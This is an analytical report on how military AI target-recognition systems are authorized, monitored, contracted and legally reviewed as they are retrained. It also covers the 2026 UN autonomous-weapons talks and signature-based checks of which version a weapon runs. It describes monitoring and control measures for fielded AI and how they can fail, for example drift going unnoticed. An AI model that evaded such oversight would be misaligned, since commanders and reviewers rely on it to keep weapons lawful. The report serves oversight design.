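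No single version is the finished product, so the military accepts one release at a time. The standard can also change between releases, because the software acquisition pathway replaces a fixed list of requirements with a strategy that follows users' needs. If soldiers ask for a system that finds more tanks and don't mention trucks, the developers will probably focus on detecting tanks.

### What continuing authorization covers

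Before anyone runs software on a military network, an authorizing official has to accept the security risk. Traditionally, the official approved the system as it stood when assessors examined it, and the approval lasted for a fixed period.

With continuing authorization, the official approves how developers build and monitor the software. Developers send each change through a pipeline, a series of automated steps that build the program, test it, scan it for weaknesses and install it. As long as the pipeline produces the agreed evidence and somebody monitors the running system, developers can release new versions without a security signature for each one.

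The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, describes software as "an evolving system that is never done" and tells the armed services to work accordingly. The evidence used to assess a release includes security scans, a record of how developers built it, and a software bill of materials, which lists the program's components. Officials elsewhere in the department must accept this evidence instead of repeating the assessment.

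Suppose the developers send version 2 of the tank finder through such a pipeline. The build record shows that the weights came from the right company and that nobody altered them on the way. The scans find no malicious code, and the program returns results within two seconds. These checks are useful because an enemy who could replace the weights could keep tanks from appearing on the screen.

Security checks would not reveal that version 2 of a target recognizer flags 20 trucks where version 1 flagged five, because they don't run the recognizer on images of trucks. A valid security authorization is therefore not evidence that target recognition still performs as it did in tests.

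The instruction encourages automated testing with every code change, and the developers can add a recognition test to the pipeline. They have to make sure the test also runs for new models, because if the program loads its weights from a separate file store, replacing them may not register as a code change.

### Where a new model enters, and who signs

The pathway leaves much of the detail to each program. For the tank finder, the sequence might look like this:

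1. The developers put the new weights into the pipeline, which builds the release and runs the security checks and any recognition tests in the program's test strategy.
2. Government testers examine the results and decide whether they need a trial of their own.
3. A government representative accepts the release under the contract.
4. The program's decision authority, or someone acting for that official, accepts the remaining risk and sends the release to the field.
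5. Units install it, and the program monitors how it performs.

The authorizing official normally signs before the first step. The legal review runs separately, so someone in the program has to tell the lawyers when a release changes the weapon.

| Who decides or reports | Question | Would the extra false alarms on trucks come up? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizing official | Is the security risk acceptable? | No |
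| Government representative | Does the release meet the contract? | Only if the contract limits false alarms |
| Operational testers | Does it work for soldiers in realistic conditions? | Yes, if the tests include civilian traffic |
| Decision authority | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Only if the test report mentions them |
| Military lawyer | May the forces use it, and with what limits? | Only if somebody sends the figures |

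All five could do their jobs properly without anyone asking about the trucks. Under the instruction, officials should also delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level", so the person who releases version 2 may work closely with the team that built it. That person will understand the software well but may be keen to see it used.

Operational testers are the most likely to notice a change. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees designated programs, and the instruction directs the office to have testers observe development early on. To avoid repeating work, testers must also accept automated test results, performance data and telemetry (the data a running system sends back) if the evidence is realistic enough. If a supplier releases a model every month and a field trial takes six weeks, the testers can't run a trial for every release.

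Telemetry is weak evidence of a recognizer's accuracy, though. It can show how many vehicles the recognizer flagged and how long each answer took, but not how many tanks it missed or, until a person checks, which flags were wrong. Where automated tests supply most of the evidence, the instruction still requires periodic, independent government tests of cybersecurity. It does not require such tests of whether a recognizer can still tell a tank from a truck, so the acquisition program has to plan those itself.

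### A targeting program on paper

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined whether the pathway gives a program office enough guidance to buy AI. It listed 20 documents that an office might need, based on the rules in November 2025. These included the pathway's own instruction, Pentagon rules on subjects such as testing and cybersecurity, the services' versions of them, and separate guidance on AI.

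They then took two invented programs through the planning phase. One combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and runs on local computers with unreliable connections. The other is an ordinary program that works out fuel-efficient flight routes. Some of the pathway's guidance is vague for all software, so the flight planner helps show which problems are particular to AI.

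Lugo and Davis scored the targeting program's guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. Explicit guidance assigns a task, requires specific content or defines what should trigger a decision. Partial guidance is relevant but too vague for different offices to apply consistently.

| Subject | Score | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in separate documents |
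| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum standard for the origin and labeling of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking data, weights, code and settings |
| Maintenance after fielding | Partial | No standard way to detect drift or decide when to retrain |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required plan or review before development starts |

The existing guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, and nothing was rated absent. A route planner produces the same output from the same input, and a person can check its calculations. The targeting program's developers have to maintain training data and monitor changes in performance, but the pathway's core documents contain little about either task.

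The maintenance score is the most relevant to drift. A 2025 White House budget office memorandum, M-25-22, gives agencies a basis for writing continued monitoring into their contracts. But Lugo and Davis found no standard method for detecting changes in incoming data and no standard threshold for retraining. Monitoring could therefore show that the tank finder's precision had fallen from 95 to 27 percent without obliging anyone to act.

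A trigger can be simple. For example, analysts could check a random sample of 100 flags each week, and the program would have to report to its testers if 12 or more were wrong. If precision is really 95 percent, chance alone would set off the trigger about once every four and a half years. If precision has fallen to 85 percent, the first weekly sample has about an 84 percent chance of setting it off. At 27 percent, the first sample is virtually certain to do so. The trigger would still miss a rise in the number of overlooked tanks. To detect that, analysts would also have to search the unflagged images.

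Lugo and Davis also warn that a program office may treat a material change to a model as an ordinary software update. The warning is plausible because retraining a recognizer and fixing a button go through the same pipeline, can be recorded on the same form, and may each appear in the release notes as a new version number.

One analyst did all the study's scoring, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. The two programs are hypothetical, and the study stops before development begins. It shows that an office could follow the written guidance and still have no drift trigger, but it can't show how many real offices lack one, since a competent team could write its own. Lugo and Davis respond that this depends on the government already knowing what to ask for, and that otherwise the contractor may define the controls.

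One proposal would create a separate AI branch of the pathway, with planning documents that state when a program must monitor, retrain, roll back or reauthorize a model. This seems sensible if the new documents replace some of the existing 20, but less so if they add to them.

### Do the new record-keeping rules reach weapons?

The September instruction came after the guidance that Lugo and Davis examined, and it could close part of the traceability gap. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that programs must add "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software" to the evidence they keep about each piece of software.

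The instruction applies to weapons in general. It covers all software throughout its life, including embedded systems (computers built into other equipment). Early research and prototypes are exempt until they enter acquisition or operational use.

It is less clear whether the record has to include a recognition model inside a weapon. If programmers use a language model to write the launcher's control code, the program has to record that model because it generated software. The model that finds tanks and picks the targets neither generates nor tests software, so on a literal reading the program could leave it out.

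One can reasonably argue for the broader reading, because the stated purpose is to make "AI-driven components" traceable and a recognizer is plainly one. The general rules on component lists and build records also apply, so the weights might be listed there as a file with a version number. But a reader can't tell from a file's name and origin which pictures the developers trained it on.

The rule that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions has a similar gap. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the code that needs review includes scripts and automated tests. Retrained weights don't fit easily into that category, although replacing them can change a weapon's behavior far more than ten lines of AI-written code can.

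Another duty in the instruction is more useful for fielded weapons. For each AI-enabled capability, the services must check performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. On any natural reading, this covers the tank finder. The value of the monitoring depends on the benchmark. Rerunning the original test images every week would give the same reassuring result even after civilian traffic returned to the roads, so someone has to label new images from the field.

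### The people who are supposed to check

Three of ten officials surveyed in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published in October 2026, did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their AI projects. The other seven said monitoring would continue after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

The six teams that reported operational risks may have looked harder than the four that reported none. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because monitoring needs people, money and access to field data, and a program should arrange these before deployment.

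Ten projects is a small sample. The Pentagon counted 378 AI projects in February 2026, and officials thought the number was probably higher. Even if GAO had chosen its ten at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The survey also took place between June and August 2025, before the Pentagon's latest push to adopt AI faster.

The evidence about central staff doesn't depend on the sample. In February 2026, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts, which left one person for every 126 projects. However, the military services do most of the work of applying the guidance, so the division never had to examine each project itself.

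The services have also had trouble getting help from one another. The working council through which they share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased problems they ran into during that time. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan were still incomplete. The Pentagon has agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem.

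### An old model is also a risk

In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly on AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. The AI strategy he issued on January 9 calls for rapid experimentation with leading commercial models and fewer bureaucratic barriers, according to Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The strategy also sets new timelines for AI development, according to GAO.

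Keeping old software in use is also risky. If version 1 of a tank-detection system misses most camouflaged tanks, soldiers have to rely on it until version 2 arrives. An old release may also contain a security hole that the enemy has already found. In 1991, corrected software for the Patriot missile defense system reached Dhahran the day after a Scud missile hit a US barracks there and killed 28 soldiers.

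The argument is stronger against slow checks than against checking in general. Comparing two versions on images that testers have already labeled takes minutes, so skipping the comparison saves almost no time. A field trial takes longer, and for an urgent update it may be right to release the model to analysts first and finish the trial afterwards.

Much also depends on what the department measures. GAO reports that the strategy calls for metrics on how new AI capabilities affect missions. If the department judges the tank finder only by how many tanks it finds, version 2 will look like a complete success.

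### Contract terms that keep acceptance meaningful

A program can do these checks only if its contract gives it the necessary information and access. M-25-22 is a starting point. According to Lugo and Davis's summary, it supports terms on independent evaluation, test data under the agency's control, rollback, and performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. The September instruction also requires contracts to secure enough intellectual property and data rights to maintain and modify the software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. For a system like the tank finder, four terms would matter most.

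The contract should first identify what the government is accepting. The supplier can compute a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters the file. It should do the same for the settings file, which holds the decision threshold, and list the training data and the software that prepares the images. The signing official can attach those codes to the acceptance record so that a unit in the field can check that it is running the accepted version.

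The second term is notice of change. NSPM-11 already requires the government's approval for material modifications, but a supplier may in good faith consider a retrained model a minor update. The contract should require notice of every change to the weights, labels, default threshold or filters, with a comparison of the old and new versions, so that the government can decide what is material. For urgent security fixes, the supplier could give notice as it installs them and send the comparison within a day or two.

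Third, the government needs its own labeled images, which the supplier has never seen, and the supplier's case-by-case test results. With these it can look for negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppliers can fairly object that detailed results can expose how a product works, but the contract can limit who sees them and for what purpose.

The Pentagon already has a template for such clauses, though it was written for another purpose. In October 2026 it issued standard contract language on political neutrality and factual accuracy in language models, as described in MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Contractors may have to document their models, and they have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. A similar clause could cover a recognizer that starts flagging trucks, but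 that deadline would be too long during a war.

The last term is a right to roll back to the previous version. This makes faster releases safer, because a bad update does less harm if a unit can remove it the same day. The supplier has to keep the old version available, which for a model that runs on the supplier's own servers means not switching it off when the new one appears. The government also has to weigh the risk of bringing back an old security hole.

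Rolling back only the weights could leave version 1 running with a threshold that nobody had tested it with. If the developers had raised the threshold to suit version 2, version 1 might miss even more tanks. The contract should define a rollback as restoring the whole accepted configuration, and units should practice it.

Program officials will learn which of these clauses work mainly by using them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommends that the Pentagon and three other agencies require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically, and all four agreed. Until the agencies put this into practice, officials who discover too late that their contract has no rollback clause may have no regular way to warn the next program.

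## Proposals for reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Contracts can entitle a government to test results for each new version and to notice of changes. Lawyers still have to decide what to do with that information while the weapon is in use. They could review the weapon repeatedly, work closer to the front or to the developers, approve certain changes in advance, or forbid changes whose effects nobody can predict. Engineers can also give soldiers a way to check that a weapon is running the version the lawyers approved.

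### Reviewing the weapon during service

Many legal scholars favor reviews that continue after deployment. One version is runtime verification, which checks a system's behavior while it runs. Reviewers first certify the weapon for a limited set of situations and acknowledge that their tests are incomplete. Developers then monitor the weapon in the field and report to the reviewers, who can reconsider the approval or order corrections. The case for this is strongest when the weapon keeps learning in the field, which is called in-situ learning.

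In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland suggest that lawyers in the field could assess small operational changes by building on the earlier reviews. Larger changes, such as adding machine learning to a weapon that had none, may need analysis at the strategic level of government.

Sanders and Copeland, both legal officers in the Australian Army, also propose a matrix that would make the later reviews easier. Each line covers one legal task, such as telling a particular military target from a civilian object, and records how well the weapon does it at different distances and in different light, terrain and weather. In their example, a drone can recognize a target to the required standard from 300 meters in clear air but only from 30 meters through smoke or cloud. The lawyers would then restrict its use in smoke. After an update, testers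 could fill in the matrix again and show the lawyers which entries had changed. The testers would have to retest every line, including those the update was not meant to affect.

Deciding which changes are small is difficult. Retraining an existing recognizer sounds like routine maintenance, so version 2 of the tank finder would probably go to a field lawyer, who might see only a note about better tank detection.

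*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, deals with a case that a rule on modifications would miss. In its main hypothetical example, autonomous drones kill several civilians because the software misreads a pattern on traditional local clothing when seen from a certain angle. The testers had included typical regional clothing but not that angle. People have discovered a fault that was there from the start, although neither the software nor the surroundings have changed. Kwik calls this discovery an "epistemic transformation".

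Kwik would therefore treat every legal approval as provisional. Lawand and colleagues already wanted new evidence to trigger another review, but Kwik wants armed forces to look for that evidence instead of waiting for incident reports. Units would track civilian harm and share their findings with one another and their superiors, and reviewers would use them to revise the approval.

Sharing accident reports matters because a platoon can learn very little from one accident. Suppose each of ten platoons averages one such accident every five months. A given platoon has about an 18 percent chance of at least one in any month, so its commander could reasonably attribute it to bad luck. The ten platoons together would average two a month. If they had ten in one month, anyone who saw all the reports should suspect the drones, because the chance of at least that many by luck alone is about 1 in 20,000.

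The accidents in Kwik's example happen within a month. A new legal review would probably take longer, so commanders have to act first. One commander might stop using the drone, and another might use it only where surveillance has found no local civilians. Kwik rejects merely checking that nobody nearby is wearing distinctive clothing, because at that point the commanders know who the victims were but have only guessed at the cause.

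Kwik's second example is a language model that advises on targets and becomes less accurate when hurried officers write urgent prompts. Kwik would take the model out of service for further tests even after engineers find the cause, because a model that reacts to urgency may also react to anger or enthusiasm.

All this requires a lot of people and data. Kwik admits that it would burden states with limited resources, and that after a strike armies mostly assess whether they hit the target and rarely count the harm to civilians. Manufacturers could reduce the work by building monitoring into their systems. Kwik also accepts that current law probably doesn't require such reviews.

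### The weapon that learns before its next review

The timing raises a more serious legal problem because Article 36 exists to stop unlawful weapons before they reach the battlefield. If a weapon learns new behavior in combat and lawyers examine it a month later, it may have operated for that month in a way nobody had reviewed.

The legal scholars who would exempt harmless optimization from a new review accept reviews after deployment only if each review, including the first, covers how the weapon behaves at the time and everything it could reasonably learn to do before the next one. The reviewers must also be sufficiently certain that the weapon won't learn to do anything else before then. In the scholars' view, the series of reviews as a whole then satisfies Article 36.

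One proposal ties the review schedule to how fast the weapon can learn. Suppose reviewers measure a false alarm rate of 1 percent and would withdraw their approval above 4 percent. If the designers can guarantee that learning raises the rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points a day, the reviewers have to finish the next review within 15 days. If the designers can't guarantee any limit, no schedule is short enough, and they have to restrict the learning or switch it off.

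The number of weapons is also a problem. Two hundred drones that learn separately can end up with 200 different models, and reviewing each one every 15 days would require more than 13 reviews a day.

The guarantee is the hardest part. Engineers can enforce some limits by putting a separate, fixed program around the learning model, for example to block any attack outside a given area. But that program can't keep the false alarm rate below 4 percent, because it can't identify which alarms are false. So the condition is realistic for limits on place, time and target type, but much harder to meet for the accuracy of target recognition.

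Kwik answers the timing problem by arguing that a reviewer only needs to reasonably believe, based on the information available at the time, that the weapon's normal use will be lawful. This is convincing for the clothing pattern, which nobody knew about, but less convincing for in-situ learning, because everyone knows in advance that the weapon will change. Repeated review is a good way to find hidden faults in an approved weapon, but it doesn't make it lawful to field a learning weapon whose limits nobody can state.

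### Lawyers in the theater

More reviews would add to the work of the US Army's central legal office, which McKee and Colclough already consider too slow. In their Lieber Institute article, they suggest that a unit's legal adviser could write a preliminary review while soldiers are still trying out a weapon. The central office would do the final review after the Army bought the weapon. Lower levels could receive more authority in wartime. The central office could also set up a board for urgent cases and use AI to help sort requests.

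Their most useful idea for retrained models is to review the base system separately from its modifications. Senior lawyers would review the base system once. Lawyers at theater level, who support operations across a region, would then check that each modification still complied with the law. Theater lawyers would have less to read because they would check only the changes, and they may know relevant local details, such as that farmers in the area cover their silage with old tires.

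Small differences can add up, however. Suppose theater lawyers approve any update that raises the false alarm rate by no more than one percentage point over the previous version. After five such updates, the rate could rise from 1 percent in the base system to 6 percent, even though every lawyer applied the rule correctly. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the base system as well as with the version it replaces.

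Modifications can also affect one another. If units can add any combination of five optional modifications, there are 32 possible configurations, and reviewing the five separately doesn't show that they work together. According to Skeel, Patriot's partly corrected clock code failed this way.

Local review also weakens the lawyers' independence. A theater lawyer works with the commander who wants the update immediately, while Britain keeps its reviewers outside the services' chains of command. Lawyers in different theaters may also disagree. That is reasonable if one region has far more civilian traffic than another, but not if the lawyers have the same facts and read the law differently.

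McKee and Colclough would keep final approval of new weapons in the legal chain above the unit, which helps with both problems. For modifications, the central office could write one standard test for all theaters and later recheck a random tenth of the theaters' decisions. The recheck wouldn't delay updates, and a lawyer who knows a decision may be rechecked has a good reason to refuse a weak request.

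### Advisers inside companies

In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies in the United States and other NATO countries, so that review runs alongside development. They argue that if reviewers first see a model when it is ready for use, any defect they find may affect every later version the company has already built on it.

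For example, an adviser might notice that the labeling instructions for a tank finder classify every pickup truck with a metal frame on the back as an armored vehicle. Correcting the instructions before training might take an afternoon. If the adviser noticed the error six versions later, the company would have to relabel the images, retrain the model and repeat its tests.

Under this proposal, the company decides when to consult the adviser. Wood and Hamilton present this as help without extra oversight, which should make companies more willing to take part. It also lets a company avoid asking about the feature that worries it most. An adviser who has spent a year helping to design a system may struggle to see its flaws, and a government reviewer may trust the adviser's opinion too readily.

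The advice doesn't replace the government's reviews. To keep the two separate, the government could bar advisers from approving any system they worked on. It could also ask for a record of the advice and how the company responded, but companies might then ask fewer awkward questions. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the conversations private and require the company to hand over all its test results, including the bad ones.

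Goussac and Liivoja propose a different way to make reviews quicker. In their Lieber Institute article previewing *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, a guide they wrote with four other experts, they warn against spending too much effort on whether a system is legally "new" or a "weapon". They would rather reviewers identify which of its functions international law regulates and check those. For the tank finder, reviewers would check how it distinguishes tanks from civilian vehicles, regardless of whether it runs on a missile launcher or an analyst's computer. Goussac and Liivoja also want states to plan legal reviews into their accelerated purchasing procedures, so that lawyers don't have to catch up afterwards.

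### Approving a range of changes in advance

All these reviews begin after somebody has made or proposed a change. Medical regulators can approve some changes in advance. In 2022, Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. If it follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application. The ordinary rules still apply to other changes.

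The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the act's main requirements for high-risk AI. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it can only serve as a model for weapon reviews.

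A comparable plan for the tank finder might look like this, assuming that analysts confirm every target before an attack:

| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining the same model design on new images of disguised tanks; any threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Changes outside the plan | New target types, cameras or regions; learning during use; less time or information for the analysts |
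| Fixed tests | Independent images of 1,000 civilian vehicles, 100 of each of ten kinds, and of 300 ordinary tanks; developers never see them |
| Limits | At most 12 civilian vehicles flagged in total and at most 5 of any one kind; at least 255 ordinary tanks found |
| Return to full review | Any failed limit; any change outside the plan; 12 or more wrong flags in a weekly sample of 100; six months since the last full review |

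Government testers would run each new version at the threshold they intend to use. If it passed, they could release it that afternoon and send the results to the lawyers. If it failed, the troops would keep the old version until the lawyers had looked at the new one.

The plan sets no minimum for finding tanks in the new disguise, because missing a tank is not a legal problem and there may be only a handful of pictures to test with at first. The testers would give the commander whatever results they had. The tests that matter most to the lawyers use civilian vehicles, which a government can photograph by the thousand before a war begins, so the system could be updated within hours without skipping those tests.

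Version 2 would fail because it flagged 4 percent of the civilian trucks in the earlier example, which would be about 40 of 1,000 vehicles. Version 3 flagged few trucks overall but picked out farm trucks loaded with tires. It might stay under the total limit of 12, but it could still fail the limit for one kind of vehicle if trucks carrying tires were one of the plan's ten kinds. If the enemy switches to hay bales, the testers should first add 100 images of civilian vehicles carrying hay.

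The limit of 12 is strict because chance affects the result. A pass gives 95 percent confidence that a version's actual false alarm rate is below about 2 percent. But a version with an actual rate of 1 percent, as good as version 1, would fail about one time in five. More test images would make such failures rarer.

Developers could also pass the test by submitting enough versions. A version with a true rate of 2 percent has about a 4 percent chance of passing. If developers submit ten such versions and the testers use fresh images each time, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. The plan should limit the number of attempts and require the testers to report every failure to the lawyers.

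Under the plan, a lawyer approves a set of limits, and troops don't receive any version outside them. A lawyer might object that this means approving versions that don't exist yet, but it comes close to meeting the condition that a review must cover everything a weapon might do before the next review. The plan suits ordinary retraining better than in-situ learning, because with retraining somebody can test each new version before anyone uses it.

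The comparison with medicine has limits. The FDA is separate from the companies it regulates, while a defense ministry may buy, use and review the same weapon. A hospital can often check a diagnosis with a biopsy, but a military may never get to inspect a truck it destroyed behind enemy lines. Enemies may also disguise their equipment to fool the software, a problem that tumor-detection software doesn't have. These differences are good reasons to have the plan expire soon and to have independent testers run it.

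### Freezing the software or banning the weapon

A simpler rule would forbid a weapon from learning after activation. Kwik points out that a frozen model is easier to test but can't adapt to new surroundings or to an enemy who changes tactics.

How much a state loses by freezing a model depends on how long the freeze lasts. If nobody may ever retrain version 1, it will go on missing 12 of every 20 disguised tanks. But a state can forbid learning during missions and still retrain the model at a base, where testers can compare the versions before release. This seems the best arrangement for target recognition at present, because the state gives up only the changes that nobody could review in time. It would not have prevented the accidents with Kwik's drones, whose software was wrong from the beginning.

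The ICRC wants to go further and ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A bridge or a house can become a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, which is much harder for software to determine. Such a rule would prohibit an update that extends an autonomous weapon's targets from tanks to houses that soldiers might be using.

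The argument for banning unpredictable weapons is that a lawyer can't honestly approve effects nobody can foresee. But no image recognizer is fully predictable. Two networks with the same design and training images can give different answers a tenth of the time. If "unpredictable" means that nobody can predict every answer, the ban would cover almost every weapon with a neural network, including weapons that do less harm than the artillery they replace.

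A more workable test is based on the harm a weapon can do. A commander who confines the weapon to two square miles of empty desert for an hour can put a limit on that harm without knowing how it will classify each rock. The same weapon would fail the test in a town. Such a ban would therefore depend on where and how forces use a weapon as well as on its software.

### The UN talks of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

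The convention's expert group worked from a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had three provisions that would matter for a changing weapon:

- States should review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets, or the effects they expect it to have.
- States should make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. These parameters would include the types of target and the area of operation.
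- Nobody may use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires in the circumstances.

The clause on modifications is clearer than the US Army's rule about "anticipated effects" because it also names target identification. Under it, Version 2 would need a review if its extra false alarms counted as significant. The clause on learning is narrower than a full freeze, so a weapon could still learn to aim better at a moving tank, but it couldn't teach itself to attack trucks.

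The first two provisions only set out what states "should" do. In March 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked the negotiators in *Box IV* (2026) to make the section on reviews and modifications mandatory.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 5. The text isn't binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. It affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version drops the references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Without the reference to traceability, the text gives states less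 reason to record which version of a weapon was running when it attacked.

The text kept its paragraph on legal reviews. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record how it understood the nearly finished text, according to a United Nations transcript. It listed the legal review paragraph among those that say "must", which sounds stronger than the "should" of the December draft. But Türkiye, which never joined Additional Protocol I, said these paragraphs only reflect obligations that each state already has. It also said the paragraph on mission parameters allows a weapon to act by itself within parameters that a human has already authorized.

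It is unclear whether the December clause on modified weapons survived. Human Rights Watch and Reuters don't mention it in their accounts, and neither did the group's chair when he presented the report a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Even if the clause survived, it would only be guidance, and states would still decide for themselves which modifications were significant.

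The chair also explained before the adoption that the report's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A drone with target-selection software installed would therefore seem to count even if its operators normally keep that mode switched off, while a drone that needs new software to select targets probably doesn't count until somebody installs it. A state could field thousands of piloted drones that don't fit the description, then make them all fit it with an overnight update.

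In November, the parties met in Geneva for the convention's Seventh Review Conference to decide what to do next. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan to negotiate them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

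The resulting mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty immediately, and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiating an instrument in October. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

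This does not change the law on weapons that are modified in service. Until at least 2028, Article 36 and national rules will probably remain the main reasons to review an updated weapon. Russia told the United Nations meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and one such objection can block a binding treaty under the convention.

### Proving which version is running

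All these rules depend on somebody knowing which software the weapon is running. Digital signatures can help. After the review, an official computes a cryptographic hash of the whole approved package, including the weights, code and settings, and signs the hash with a secret key. The weapon carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. When the weapon starts, it computes the hash again and won't run if the hash and the signature don't match.

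A commander can also check a weapon remotely. The commander's computer sends the weapon a random number, and a security chip in the weapon returns a signed message containing that number and the hash of the software the weapon has loaded. Because the number is different each time, an intruder can't pass the check by replaying an earlier response.

These checks would stop a mechanic from installing an unapproved model and would expose two versions running under one name. But they depend on people protecting the secret key, because anyone who steals it can sign anything.

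Old versions are also a problem, because their signatures stay valid after the lawyers withdraw approval. Engineers can make the weapon reject any version older than the newest it has run, but that would also stop a unit from returning to version 1 if version 2 is faulty. To allow the return, the approving office would have to sign version 1 again as a new release.

Signatures identify the software, and logs record what it did. Kwik suggests design standards could require AI systems to record all their inputs and outputs, much like flight recorders on commercial aircraft. If each entry includes a hash of the one before it, an investigator can tell whether somebody has removed or altered an entry in the middle of the log. The entry for each attack should include the model version, the threshold, the operator's order and the image the model received.

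A drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its own log. It could transmit the entries during the flight, but not if the enemy is jamming its radio. The launch crew can at least save the software's hash and the settings before takeoff, so investigators could determine what the drone was running, though not what its sensors detected.

In-situ learning makes the signature less useful. The first time the weapon adjusts its weights, the hash changes completely, whether the adjustment is harmless or dangerous. The signature then proves only which version the weapon started from. Engineers could save a copy of the learned model at intervals, have testers examine it and have an official sign it, but that would amount to ordinary retraining with data from the field.

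Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the weapon still behaves as it did in the tests. The tank finder lost most of its precision when the traffic around it changed, although the file was the same. Kwik's drones would have passed every signature check while they were killing civilians. A dirty lens can change the images a recognizer receives, and an urgent prompt can change a language model's answer. Somebody has to compare the log with what was actually there to notice these problems.

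Checking another country's weapon is harder still. Goussac and Liivoja note in their Lieber Institute article that states have no agreed system for verifying one another's military AI. Türkiye insisted in September that the UN text must not require anyone to share source code or training data. A state could publish the hash of an approved version without revealing the software. After a disputed attack, it could show the file to investigators, who could confirm that it matched the hash. They would still need the weapon's log, or a readable computer from the wreckage, to show that the weapon had been running that version.
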